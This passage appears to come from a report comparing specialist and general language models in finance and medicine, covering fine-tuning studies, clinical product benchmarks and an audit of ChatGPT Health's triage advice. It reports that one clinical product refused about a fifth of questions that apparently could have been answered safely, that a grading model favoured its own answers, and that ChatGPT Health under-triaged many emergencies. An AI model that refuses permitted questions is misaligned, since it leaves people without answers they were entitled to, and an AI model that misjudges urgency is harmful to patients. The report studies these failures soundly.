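The researchers also trained both models in each pair on the individual question sets. After this training, the medical models kept a small lead on medical knowledge, 1.6 points on average, but had no consistent advantage on clinical notes. One likely reason is that most of the medical models were trained on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and the training data for general models often includes those papers already.

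The training method also matters. Vishwanath and colleagues tested two medical models built on Llama 3 8B. Meerkat resisted distracting sentences significantly better than the base model, but UltraMedical did not.

### Spotting errors in financial documents

A specialist model can outperform its base model and still be a poor choice. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese, containing 4,123 deliberate errors. These ranged from impossible dates to a growth rate that contradicted a table elsewhere in the document. Models had to find the faulty sentence and name the type of error.

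The score is F1, which combines precision (P), the share of the model's reports that were correct, with recall (R), the share of the errors that it found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Two of the models, Dianjin-R1-7B and Fin-R1, are financial models trained from the same general model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Model | Kind | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General, base of both financial models | 9.85 |
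| Fin-R1 | Financial | 3.19 |
| Dianjin-R1-7B | Financial | 15.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Newer general | 17.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | Newer general | 39.99 |
| Qwen3-14B | Newer general | 43.15 |
| GPT-4o | General | 48.34 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on this task | General, then fine-tuned | 53.85 |
| Human reviewers | | 63.63 |

After financial training, Dianjin scored 6 points higher than its base model, while Fin-R1 scored almost 7 points lower than its own. Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of similar size, scored two and a half times as high as Dianjin. Even with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B did slightly better than Dianjin, which was trained to reason about finance.

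GPT-4o's place in the table is less certain. The researchers used GPT-4o to insert the errors and to screen out unsuitable ones before experts checked the rest, which may have favoured errors it could recognise. They tested it in May 2025, so the table is also weak evidence about the best commercial models of 2026. Neither problem affects the comparison between Dianjin, its base model and Qwen3.

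Training on the task itself worked much better than general financial training. He and colleagues generated more documents with errors and fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on them, which raised its score by 10.7 points. Its score for finding ambiguous wording rose from 2.13 to 26.42, and for conflicting statements from 29.21 to 51.06. Its results on five other financial tasks changed by no more than about two points. But the training documents came from the same automatic process as the test, so the model may partly have learned what GPT-4o's invented errors look like. It could find accountants' mistakes harder to detect.

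### Learning the answer format

Fine-tuning also teaches a model how to present its answers. If a test accepts only one format, a model trained on that format will look more expert than one that was not. Khaybullina (2026), in *FinVector-Market-4B*, separated the effect of format from that of expertise by testing a small general model, Qwen3.5-4B, and a financial version of it. Each model answered the same 600 questions twice, once with a description of the required format and once without.

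Khaybullina, an independent researcher, trained the financial version on 17,489 examples using LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. There were about 21 million added weights, roughly half a percent of the model's size, and training took 32 minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip. The tasks included judging whether a central bank's statement favoured higher or lower interest rates, answering numerical questions about company reports, setting up calculations and predicting how markets would respond in invented scenarios.

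Every answer had to be in JSON, a strict format that other software can read. Without a description of the format, the general model produced no valid JSON in 600 attempts and so could earn no credit. With the description, 91.3% of its answers were valid. The scores in the other three conditions were:

| Measure | General model, format described | Financial model, format described | Financial model, no description |
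|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 91.3% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Tone of central-bank statements | 80.0% | 84.0% | 86.7% |
| Questions about company reports | 14.7% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Correct calculation | 48.0% | 82.7% | 85.3% |
| Direction of market effects | 52.4% | 87.2% | 96.4% |
| Labels in market scenarios | 20.1% | 89.5% | 97.7% |

On central-bank statements, a comparison without the format description would have shown a gain of almost 87 points for the financial model. With the description, the gain is 4 points, or three more correct answers out of 75. Nearly all of the model's apparent advantage on that task came from knowing the format, which the maker could have supplied in the prompt.

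On the other tasks a large gain remained, but some of it came from learning the test's conventions. In the market scenarios, half of the 750 labels were the fixed word "conditional". The general model got none of these labels right and the financial model got them all, which accounts for 375 of the 520 additional labels the financial model got right, or 72% of its gain. On the 375 labels that required a judgement about market direction, the number correct rose from 151 to 296, although Khaybullina's software had generated the "correct" directions and they were not confirmed against real market movements.

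The questions about company reports had a different weakness, since 53 of the 75 used annual reports that also appeared in the training data. On the other 22, the general model got 2 right and the financial model got 8. This improvement is about as large in percentage points as the one on the full set, so the overlap probably did not cause it, but 22 questions are too few to be confident. Khaybullina also keeps the test questions private, so nobody else can check the individual answers.

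The remaining gains are large enough that fine-tuning very probably taught this model something useful about the tasks. But a well-written prompt would already give a product the benefit of the format, so the product's maker should expect the smaller gain.

### Developers' reports of gains in finance

The strongest evidence for specialist training in finance comes from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. In *Agentar-Fin-R1*, Zheng, Du and colleagues (2025) trained financial versions of two Qwen3 models and reported their average accuracy on three financial tests. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 67.93% to 77.63%, and the 32-billion-parameter model from 72.66% to 81.47%. The larger model also beat two leading reasoning models of the time, DeepSeek-R1 (76.73%) and OpenAI's o1 (73.50%).

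This result meets Jeong and colleagues' main requirement because it compares each model with its own base. Ant Group created one of the three tests, but the smaller model gained 8.8 and 11.2 points on the other two, so a favourable in-house test cannot explain the improvement. Its score rose from 32% to 63% on 100 questions that it had to answer using only supplied data, which is close to what a model does in a retrieval product. Performance on general mathematics and science hardly changed.

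Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, which raised the smaller model's average financial score by about 8.5 points. A further stage that included reinforcement learning added about one point. Zheng and colleagues did not choose prompts separately for each model or test how much of the gain was due to answer format, so the benefit to a product with a good prompt may be smaller than these gains.

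Their results also support the finding about Dianjin. On the same three tests, Dianjin-R1-7B averaged 63.23%, lower than Qwen3-8B without specialist training, and the 32-billion-parameter version of Dianjin-R1 scored the same as Qwen3-32B.

The French company Dragon LLM had less consistent results. Caillaut and colleagues, who work there, compared its financial models with the general ones on 13 English financial tests. The model based on Llama 3.1 70B beat its base on seven and lost on six. The one based on Gemma 3 12B won five, lost four and tied four. Only the model based on Qwen3 32B was clearly better, with 11 wins and two losses. The researchers nevertheless describe the financial models as consistently better, and they do not say which differences could be due to chance.

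The researchers also tested how well the models answered from retrieved documents, using a language model to grade the answers against reference answers. In its grading, the rate of incorrect claims fell after financial training from 34% to 22% for Llama, from 21% to 12% for Qwen and from 21% to 18% for Gemma. But it rated all three models' answers as less accurate and less complete, and found that Llama and Gemma made more claims that the documents did not support.

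None of these figures is very reliable. Caillaut and colleagues found that many of the reference answers were poor. For the original Llama, the rates of correct and incorrect claims add up to 121%, so they can't be shares of the same claims. The judge also made obvious mistakes. In the cash-flow example, both answers were guesses based on a row without headings, but the judge gave the general model full marks for faithfulness to the document and the financial model 0.2 out of 1. The financial models write shorter answers, which may have lowered their scores even when the content was sound.

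Fine-tuning also changed behaviour unrelated to finance. The Qwen model's score on a programming test fell from 88% to 50%. On prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, training on the same data roughly tripled one model's average toxicity score and nearly quadrupled another's, but cut the scores of two others by half or more. The absolute scores stayed low, but the base model's safety results may no longer apply after fine-tuning, so the maker has to repeat the tests.

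All of these paired tests used open models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. None of them shows what specialist training would do to GPT, Claude or Gemini, which many commercial products run on. Caillaut and colleagues expect stronger base models to be harder to improve. Their test of financial abbreviations fits that view, with accuracy in English rising by 10 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and by 5 for the 70-billion-parameter one. However, Ant Group's larger model gained almost as much as its smaller one.

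### Predictions from hospital records

Specialist training has a clearer advantage when it uses data that general models have never seen. Hospitals hold millions of private patient notes, written in a very different style from published papers. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Sangwon and colleagues (2025) used such records from NYU Langone Health in New York to build Lang1, a family of models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters. The training text contained 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from patient records and 627 billion from the internet.

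One study tested models on predictions that affect a hospital's costs, capacity and quality of care. General models used without further training scored between 1.6 and 27 points of AUC lower than smaller models trained on clinical notes. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the predicted outcome than to one who did not. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect model scores 100%, so a 27-point gap is more than half of the distance between them.

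The study shows that a general model can score well on medical exams without being good at predicting what will happen to a hospital's patients. Fine-tuning on the prediction tasks does not fully explain Lang1's advantage. When both were fine-tuned, its 1-billion-parameter version outperformed general models up to 70 times its size, which suggests that the hospital's records in its initial training helped. But Jiang and colleagues trained Lang1 from scratch, so there is no general base model to compare it with, and the results cannot show how much of its lead came from those records rather than from other differences between the models.

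## Clinical products compared with general models

Researchers can only test a commercial clinical product as a whole, by putting the same questions to it and to general models and comparing the answers. They cannot switch off one layer to see what it contributes. General models did better in one of the main comparisons published since late 2025, and clinical products did better in two others. The results differ partly because the researchers asked for different kinds of advice and measured different failures.

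### The *Nature Medicine* study

The most disputed comparison comes from NYU Langone Health. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenEvidence and Wolters Kluwer's UpToDate Expert AI against GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Nature Medicine* published a heavily revised version in June 2026 as *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. The revision replaced the general models with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and added a blind test on clinicians' own questions. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, the researchers added this test because a referee had objected that no physician had judged the answers.

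Two of the three tests used public benchmarks. For MedQA, the systems answered 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and GPT-4.1 compared each final answer with the key. For HealthBench, they replied to 500 health messages. The researchers had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade every reply against the benchmark's physician-written criteria and took the majority verdict.

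The general models scored higher than the products on both benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 came first on HealthBench. For a system that gets 90% of 500 questions right, sampling error is about 2.6 percentage points either way, so tests of this size can detect moderate differences in knowledge but not small ones. The products were also at a disadvantage because the researchers collected their benchmark answers between September and November 2025 but ran the general models in February 2026.

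For the third test, the researchers took 100 questions that NYU clinicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT during patient care. They gave these questions to the two products, the three general models and Google's AI Overview, the free summary shown with search results. Twelve US clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Three of the clinicians scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, and could flag it as harmful or hallucinated or add notes. The researchers later sorted the 101 notes on low-scoring answers by type of error, leaving out refusals.

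| System | Mean rating (1–4) | Notes of factual error | Notes of safety-critical omission | Notes of disorganised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 4 | 12 | 13 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

All 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the two products, which did no better than Google's free summary. However, the clinicians agreed poorly about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was between 0.10 and 0.20. Their scores were usually within a point of each other, but this is expected on a four-point scale when most answers score 3 or 4. One clinician's score for one answer is therefore unreliable, but the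 averages are much steadier because each is based on 300 sets of ratings.

OpenEvidence had the lowest score for clarity, 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. The notes only partly support this. Notes on OpenEvidence mention disorganised answers 13 times, against five times for the other systems combined, but they also mention missing safety-critical information 12 times. Leaving a note was optional, so these counts show which complaints were common, not how often errors occurred.

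UpToDate Expert AI refused 19% of the questions, while Google's summary refused 6% and the other systems 1% to 3%.

### What 100 questions can reveal about harm

The clinicians' flags showed no significant difference between the six systems in harmful content (P = 0.55) or hallucinations (P = 0.42). This does not mean that the systems are equally safe, because serious harm is rare and 100 questions are too few to measure it. Suppose that a system gives a harmful answer to 3% of questions. The chance that it answers 100 questions without a single harmful answer is

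(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about one in twenty. A perfect record on 100 questions is therefore compatible with a harm rate of almost 3%.

Comparing two systems is harder still. If one gave harmful answers to three questions and the other to one different question, two equally safe systems would show a split at least that uneven about 62% of the time. If one system gave no harmful answers, the other would need to give six for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A tester would need roughly 800 questions to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between harmful-answer rates of 1% and 3%.

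The NYU test could easily have missed a difference of two harmful answers per hundred in either direction. Physicians send OpenEvidence more than a million questions a day, so two more harmful answers per hundred would mean at least 20,000 more every day.

### Objections and replies

Both vendors rejected the study. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reports that OpenEvidence publicly accused it of bias and bad methods. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* adds that the company demanded a retraction and an apology. It alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest, because they had asked to use its programming interface (API) for a competing in-house product and the paper appeared after the company declined. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the journal and its institution required. A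 rival project would justify checking the work carefully, but it would not explain why 12 clinicians who could not see the systems' names preferred the general models.

The researchers typed questions into the products' websites by hand but queried the general models through APIs. A referee objected that a website can add hidden instructions, shorten answers or change their layout. The researchers replied that the products had no public API and that clinicians have to use the websites anyway. The referee suggested matching the length and format of the answers, but the researchers declined, saying that a confusing layout is a real defect for the reader.

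That reply works if the aim is to compare products as clinicians use them, but the clarity result needs more caution. Copying text out of a web page can damage its formatting or cut it short. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvidence's API in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* to avoid this problem. Some of the disorganisation that NYU's clinicians complained about may therefore have come from copying. The general models had an advantage because they were tested through the bare API, which is not what a doctor gets when opening ChatGPT in a browser.

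The referees also worried that the general models had seen MedQA and HealthBench during training. Daniel Nadler, a co-founder of OpenEvidence, made the same complaint much more harshly. The researchers responded with the set of 100 questions from clinicians, which had never been public and on which the general models also ranked above the products. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. It might also have helped the products, if their underlying models had seen the benchmarks too.

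Wolters Kluwer objected that the sample was limited and non-reproducible, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard. The researchers released their scoring guide and some sample questions but kept the rest private, so nobody outside NYU can repeat the full test. The objection about a reference standard is also fair, because the clinicians graded from their own knowledge and an error that none of the three raters recognised would have passed. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, thinks that overall ratings of this kind favour general models because those models write more fluently.

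A separate problem is that OpenAI created HealthBench. In the first version of the study, an OpenAI model was also the only grader, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came first. A referee criticised this as "epistemic circularity". The researchers then brought in graders from three companies, and they now treat HealthBench as supplementary to the clinicians' ratings. The remaining bias is hard to estimate. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found that leading models often disagreed with physicians and with each other when grading the same answers, but did not systematically favour their own. But Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Neither problem explains why the clinicians rated Gemini highest, or why Claude also did better than the products.

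Finally, refusing may be the safe thing to do. When a referee asked whether the systems deferred appropriately, the researchers answered with the refusal rates, but those alone cannot show whether UpToDate Expert AI refused the right questions. The general models answered nearly all the questions without a detectable rise in harm. This suggests that many of the refused questions could have been answered safely, though the test was too small to settle this.

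Refusals may also account for the product's low average. If every refusal received the lowest score of 1, the 81 answered questions must have averaged about 3.68, slightly above Gemini's overall figure. The notes are consistent with this, since UpToDate Expert AI drew 20 complaints apart from refusals, about as many as GPT-5.2 (21) and Claude (19). A hospital might reasonably prefer a product that answers well and sometimes declines, but a doctor with an urgent question would have to look elsewhere about one time in five.

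### Why the study cannot isolate the wrapper

The NYU study compares two products with newer or better general models that a clinician could use instead. It is much weaker evidence of how the products' additions to their base models affect the answers, because neither vendor names its base model. OpenEvidence averaged 3.24 on the clinicians' questions. Its document search and instructions improved the answers if its base model would have averaged 3.0 without them, but made the answers worse if it would have averaged 3.5.

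The general models could also search the web, so the comparison was between products that drew on curated libraries and models that drew on the open web. Retrieved passages may have distracted the products' models, as textbook paragraphs did in the earlier MedQA experiments, or the models may have been weaker. The researchers suggest that scale and general reasoning may matter more than specialist tuning for some tasks, but acknowledge that they cannot tell why the products did worse.

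### NOHARM and the cost of leaving things out

A clinical product came first on the benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Stanford, Harvard and other institutions. The benchmark uses 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for written advice. It covers 4,249 possible actions across the cases, such as ordering a particular test, starting a drug or sending the patient to hospital. Three physicians rated each action for its likely benefit and harm, including the harm of leaving it out. A system could therefore lose marks for recommending something dangerous or omitting something essential.

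In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to the immunotherapy drug nivolumab. She wants to continue, and her next dose is in two weeks. The plan in one GPT-5.5 answer was to hold that dose, involve her oncologist and refer her urgently to an allergist. The plan in one Gemini 2.5 Pro answer was to give the infusion more slowly, with drugs to prevent another reaction. The second plan exposes her to a potentially life-threatening risk, though both read like sensible medical plans.

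The first version of the benchmark, from December 2025, tested 31 models and products. Its overall score combined safety, completeness and restraint, meaning how far a system avoided actions of doubtful value. ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* lists LiSA 1.0, a clinical assistant from AMBOSS, first with 62.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed with 59.9%, then the clinical product Glass Health with 59.0% and GPT-5 with 58.3%. Much of LiSA's narrow lead came from completeness, where it scored highest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on safety. When Wu and colleagues counted the cases with at least one severe error, LiSA was statistically indistinguishable from four general models.

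This version did not test OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI. Wu and colleagues contacted seven companies that sold clinical products with document search, but only AMBOSS and Glass Health could offer an API. The first NOHARM result and the NYU result are compatible because they come from tests of different products.

Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors, which helps explain why completeness matters so much on this benchmark. However, the number of actions a model recommended had no significant relationship with its number of harmful errors, so a model had to recommend the right actions, not just more of them. The effect of instructions also depended on the model. GPT-5 tended to recommend too little, and a prompt that encouraged it to recommend more made it safer. Making Gemini 2.5 Flash less restrained made it less safe because it already recommended a lot.

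The July 2026 revision added ten altered versions of each case to test whether changes in presentation affected the advice. Its main score is a form of F1 that counts a severe error three times as much as a moderate one and 24 times as much as a mild one. Four clinical products outperformed the best general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the best open-weight model. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports that LiSA scored 86.15% and that its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases. Recommending nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

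General models needed a prompt asking for complete answers to reach their best scores, while the clinical products did well without one. Some of the products' advantage may therefore come from instructions that a user could write in a paragraph. The products were also more consistent when the cases changed, which would be harder to copy with a prompt alone.

The 1,100 versions provide less evidence than their number suggests, because a system that mishandles one version of a case will often mishandle the others too. Wu and colleagues report a correlation within cases, ρ, of 0.5 to 0.85. With 11 versions of each case, the equivalent number of unrelated cases is

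1,100 / (1 + 10ρ)

which gives about 116 to 183. This is enough to find large differences between systems, but close rankings among the leaders are less certain.

Vendors have nevertheless advertised those rankings heavily. *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI* (Mullie, 2026) claimed first place in safety for the clinical assistant Doximity Ask. Two weeks later, AMBOSS claimed the highest score and the lowest rate of severe errors for LiSA. In a press release carried by Webull, *Physicians Choose OpenEvidence Over Every Other AI Chatbot Combined*, OpenEvidence advised taking the benchmark "with a grain of salt" because it had not been peer reviewed. The company instead emphasised how often doctors in a related trial chose OpenEvidence, which is evidence of popularity rather than safety.

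Phull (2026), in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, reports that Doximity Ask also beat the newer general models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 in a later comparison. Phull is Doximity's chief medical officer. The post gives no scores, so it does not show how large the lead was. The benchmark's researchers have little obvious reason to favour clinical vendors, and several disclose consulting work for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell general models.

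NOHARM also helps explain why the NYU clinicians found no difference in harm. They flagged an answer if they noticed a danger while reading it, but a missing test is harder to notice than a dangerous statement unless the reader already has the test in mind. NOHARM catches omissions more reliably because it checks every answer against a list of actions that specialists have rated. It also requires a full plan for a patient, while many point-of-care questions call for a single fact. A product that is good at producing complete plans might have no advantage on a question about a drug dose.

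Wu and colleagues used eight general models to generate the list of possible actions, which physicians then reviewed. A clinical product might therefore earn no credit for a useful action that none of those models had suggested. This would favour the general models, so it cannot explain the clinical products' lead. The cases came from outpatient consultations at one health system, so the results may not carry over to emergencies or routine appointments.

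### A comparison with later models

Feng and colleagues came closest to repeating the NYU test with newer models. In June 2026 they compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, again with web search switched on for the general models. They used 620 questions that physicians had asked on OpenEvidence, lightly reworded for privacy, and 187 questions from HealthBench. Afrasyab later drew questions from the OpenEvidence set for the overconfidence experiment.

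Instead of scoring each answer separately, 149 physicians compared two unlabelled answers to a question in their own specialty. For each system, the win difference is

(wins − losses) / number of comparisons

A score of zero means that physicians preferred the system as often as they preferred its competitors. In the main analysis, on OpenEvidence's questions and without citations shown, the results in percentage points were:

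| Quality | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Ease of checking | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

The 95% interval for OpenEvidence's accuracy score runs from 18.4 to 30.8, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The score fell to 9.6 when only a "much better" answer counted as a win, so many of its wins were slight. OpenEvidence's largest lead was for source quality, even though these physicians could not see the citations. They may have relied on guidelines named in the text, or rated the sources higher for answers they already liked.

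Answer length explains some of the result. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and complete. But OpenEvidence still had an accuracy score of +17.2 when its answer was shorter.

OpenEvidence's involvement is a bigger concern. It sent the invitations, collected the ratings and paid the physicians, although Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with it and analysed the data without knowing which system was which. It invited 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the survey. Physicians who like OpenEvidence may have been more willing to take part, but those without an account also preferred its answers, although its accuracy score was lower among them (+22.6) than among account holders (+33.8).

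The source of the questions could matter more. Doctors probably ask OpenEvidence different questions than they ask a general chatbot, and the company can tune its product to the questions it receives. NYU's questions were ones that clinicians had chosen to ask a version of GPT. In each study, the questions came from users of one type of product, clinical or general, and that type performed better.

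HealthBench is a more neutral test because neither set of users wrote its questions. Physicians still preferred OpenEvidence on these questions, but its accuracy score fell to +14.1 (interval 3.3 to 25.3). The drop suggests that the choice of questions explains some, but not all, of the main result.

So OpenEvidence did better than general models on HealthBench questions in one study and worse in the other. NYU used language models to grade the answers, while Feng and colleagues used physicians. This may not be the main reason for the reversal, because when Feng and colleagues had three general models compare the same pairs of answers, the models' choices of the best system mostly matched the physicians'. The fixed criteria that NYU's graders applied, NYU's use of answers collected from the website, or changes in OpenEvidence between September 2025 and June 2026 may matter more.

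The preference scores do not measure how often any of these systems fails. Against GPT-5.5, OpenEvidence won on accuracy in 45.0% of comparisons and lost in 14.7%, so the physicians judged the two about equal in the remaining 40.3%. A win for OpenEvidence could mean that GPT-5.5 made a dangerous error, or that both answers were correct and OpenEvidence's was more precise.

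## An audit of ChatGPT Health without a comparison model

In the studies of OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, general models answered the same questions as the products. The first independent test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for the public, tested no other system. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the product judged the urgency of a medical problem. In the study's best-known result, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it advised less urgent care than the patient needed. The study is good evidence that the product mishandled certain cases in January 2026, but it can't show whether ordinary ChatGPT would have handled them better.

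### How the test worked

The researchers, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests, for a total of 60 cases. Three physicians on the team independently rated the urgency of each case using published guidelines, and they agreed almost perfectly. Half of the cases had one correct urgency level, and the rest had two acceptable neighbouring levels.

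The researchers made 16 variations of each case by changing the patient's race and sex, adding or leaving out another person's opinion of the symptoms, and adding or leaving out an obstacle to care, such as lack of insurance. They entered all 960 prompts on the product's website between 9 and 11 January, starting two days after the product launched, and opened a new conversation for each prompt.

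The prompt asked for a short explanation, a letter from A to D and a confidence percentage. It also told the product to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. For the cases with one correct level, the results were:

| Correct advice | Cases | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | | 64.8% |
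| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | |

The product did best on cases of moderate urgency. It under-triaged the case in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies, each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The newsletter article *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies* therefore wrongly reported that these patients "were told to stay home".

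Some of the overly urgent advice looks reasonable. When a 24-year-old with a sore throat had a negative strep test, the product always advised staying at home. Without the test result, it advised seeing a doctor within two days in 13 of 16 responses, sometimes to check for strep. The physicians had assigned the same correct answer to both versions.

The confidence percentages averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, so users could hardly use them to spot mistakes. General models can have the same problem. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the models reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

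### A missed asthma attack

One of the emergency cases was a 36-year-old who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. The patient's blood oxygen was 93–94%, and peak flow, a measure of how fast someone can breathe out, was 320 litres a minute against a personal best of 520. Carbon dioxide in the blood was slightly raised, a sign that the patient was not moving enough air. Together these findings can mean that respiratory failure is approaching, so the physicians chose the emergency department.

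ChatGPT Health advised a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 responses. It flagged the carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. When the case included only symptoms, it made the same mistake in 15 of 16 responses.

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. The other five involved a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. The product recognised the condition but treated it as mild, citing details such as normal potassium. When the prompt gave only the patient's symptoms, the product recommended the emergency department in all 16 variations. In four of the five failures, the prompt described the patient as Black. With eight responses in each group, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 28% of the time.

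### Two conditions, 64 responses

The 64 emergency responses came from only four cases, two of asthma and two of ketoacidosis. As with the altered cases in NOHARM, they are therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests. The failures per case ranged from 0 of 16 to 15 of 16, which implies a correlation within cases of about 0.6, so the equivalent number of unrelated cases is

64 / (1 + 15 × 0.6) ≈ 6

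Three failures in six such cases would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 12% to 88%.

A referee made a similar objection in the study's *Peer Review File*, writing that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations hardly affect its answers. After an earlier comment about the small number of emergencies, the researchers had added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection. The product sent all 128 of these patients to the emergency department. Including them lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither rate estimates how often the product misses real emergencies, because each depends on which conditions the researchers chose.

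### Other people's opinions and the crisis banner

In the cases with two acceptable levels, adding a friend's or relative's opinion raised the number of responses that departed from the product's usual answer from 8 of 240 to 32 of 240. The study's abstract attributes this to people playing symptoms down, but some of the added opinions were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 departures were towards less urgent care. Nearly all of the departures stayed within the acceptable range. In the clear cases that needed a doctor within two days or emergency care, the product under-triaged in 15 of 112 responses with an added opinion and 20 of 112 without one, a difference that chance could explain.

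The researchers also checked whether a banner linking to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline appeared when a patient reported suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had a method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case gave only symptoms, but in none after the researchers added normal laboratory results. They then tested five more scenarios. Across all seven, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses, and those 41 came from only 4 of the 14 cases.

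Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes a senior researcher who called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the evidence for that is weak. The alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, and in 23 of 96 responses to patients with active thoughts but no method. All 23 came from a single scenario. The researchers told the referees that they found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity. The results do show that users could not rely on the banner to appear.

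The banner is part of the platform, not the model's written answer, so this is a failure of the wrapper. The researchers did not check whether ordinary ChatGPT would have shown the banner for the same messages.

### OpenAI's reply and the referees' doubts

OpenAI responded that people use the product differently from how the audit tested it. According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, a spokesperson said that ChatGPT Health was meant for conversations in which users add context, and that few people had access yet. Gizmodo reported that the company argued that follow-up questions can change the assessment of risk.

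When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". But in the same announcement, it said physicians had helped shape "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", which is close to what the study measured.

The referees also doubted that the test resembled real use. One noted that people in an emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than open a chatbot. Another said patients would not write prompts like these, and suggested letting the product answer freely, then matching its advice to the four levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that some users will bring emergencies to the product anyway, and that even rare failures can cause harm when so many people use it. They kept requiring a letter as the answer because it made scoring reproducible, but acknowledged this as a limitation and confirmed that they had tried no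 other wording.

They also argued that real users would probably get worse results, because their messages are less complete than the test cases. That is plausible for a single message, but in a conversation the product could ask for the missing details. The study did not test this.

### The same cases on general models

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 cases to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only the basic variation of each case, in which the patient is a white man and no opinion or obstacle is added. With the original prompt, the models gave an acceptable answer 81.8% of the time. ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0% on the same 60 prompts, so with all levels of urgency combined, it did about as well as these mostly newer models.

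In a separate experiment, the researchers ran all 16 variations of the two symptoms-only emergencies on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how often each system correctly chose the emergency department:

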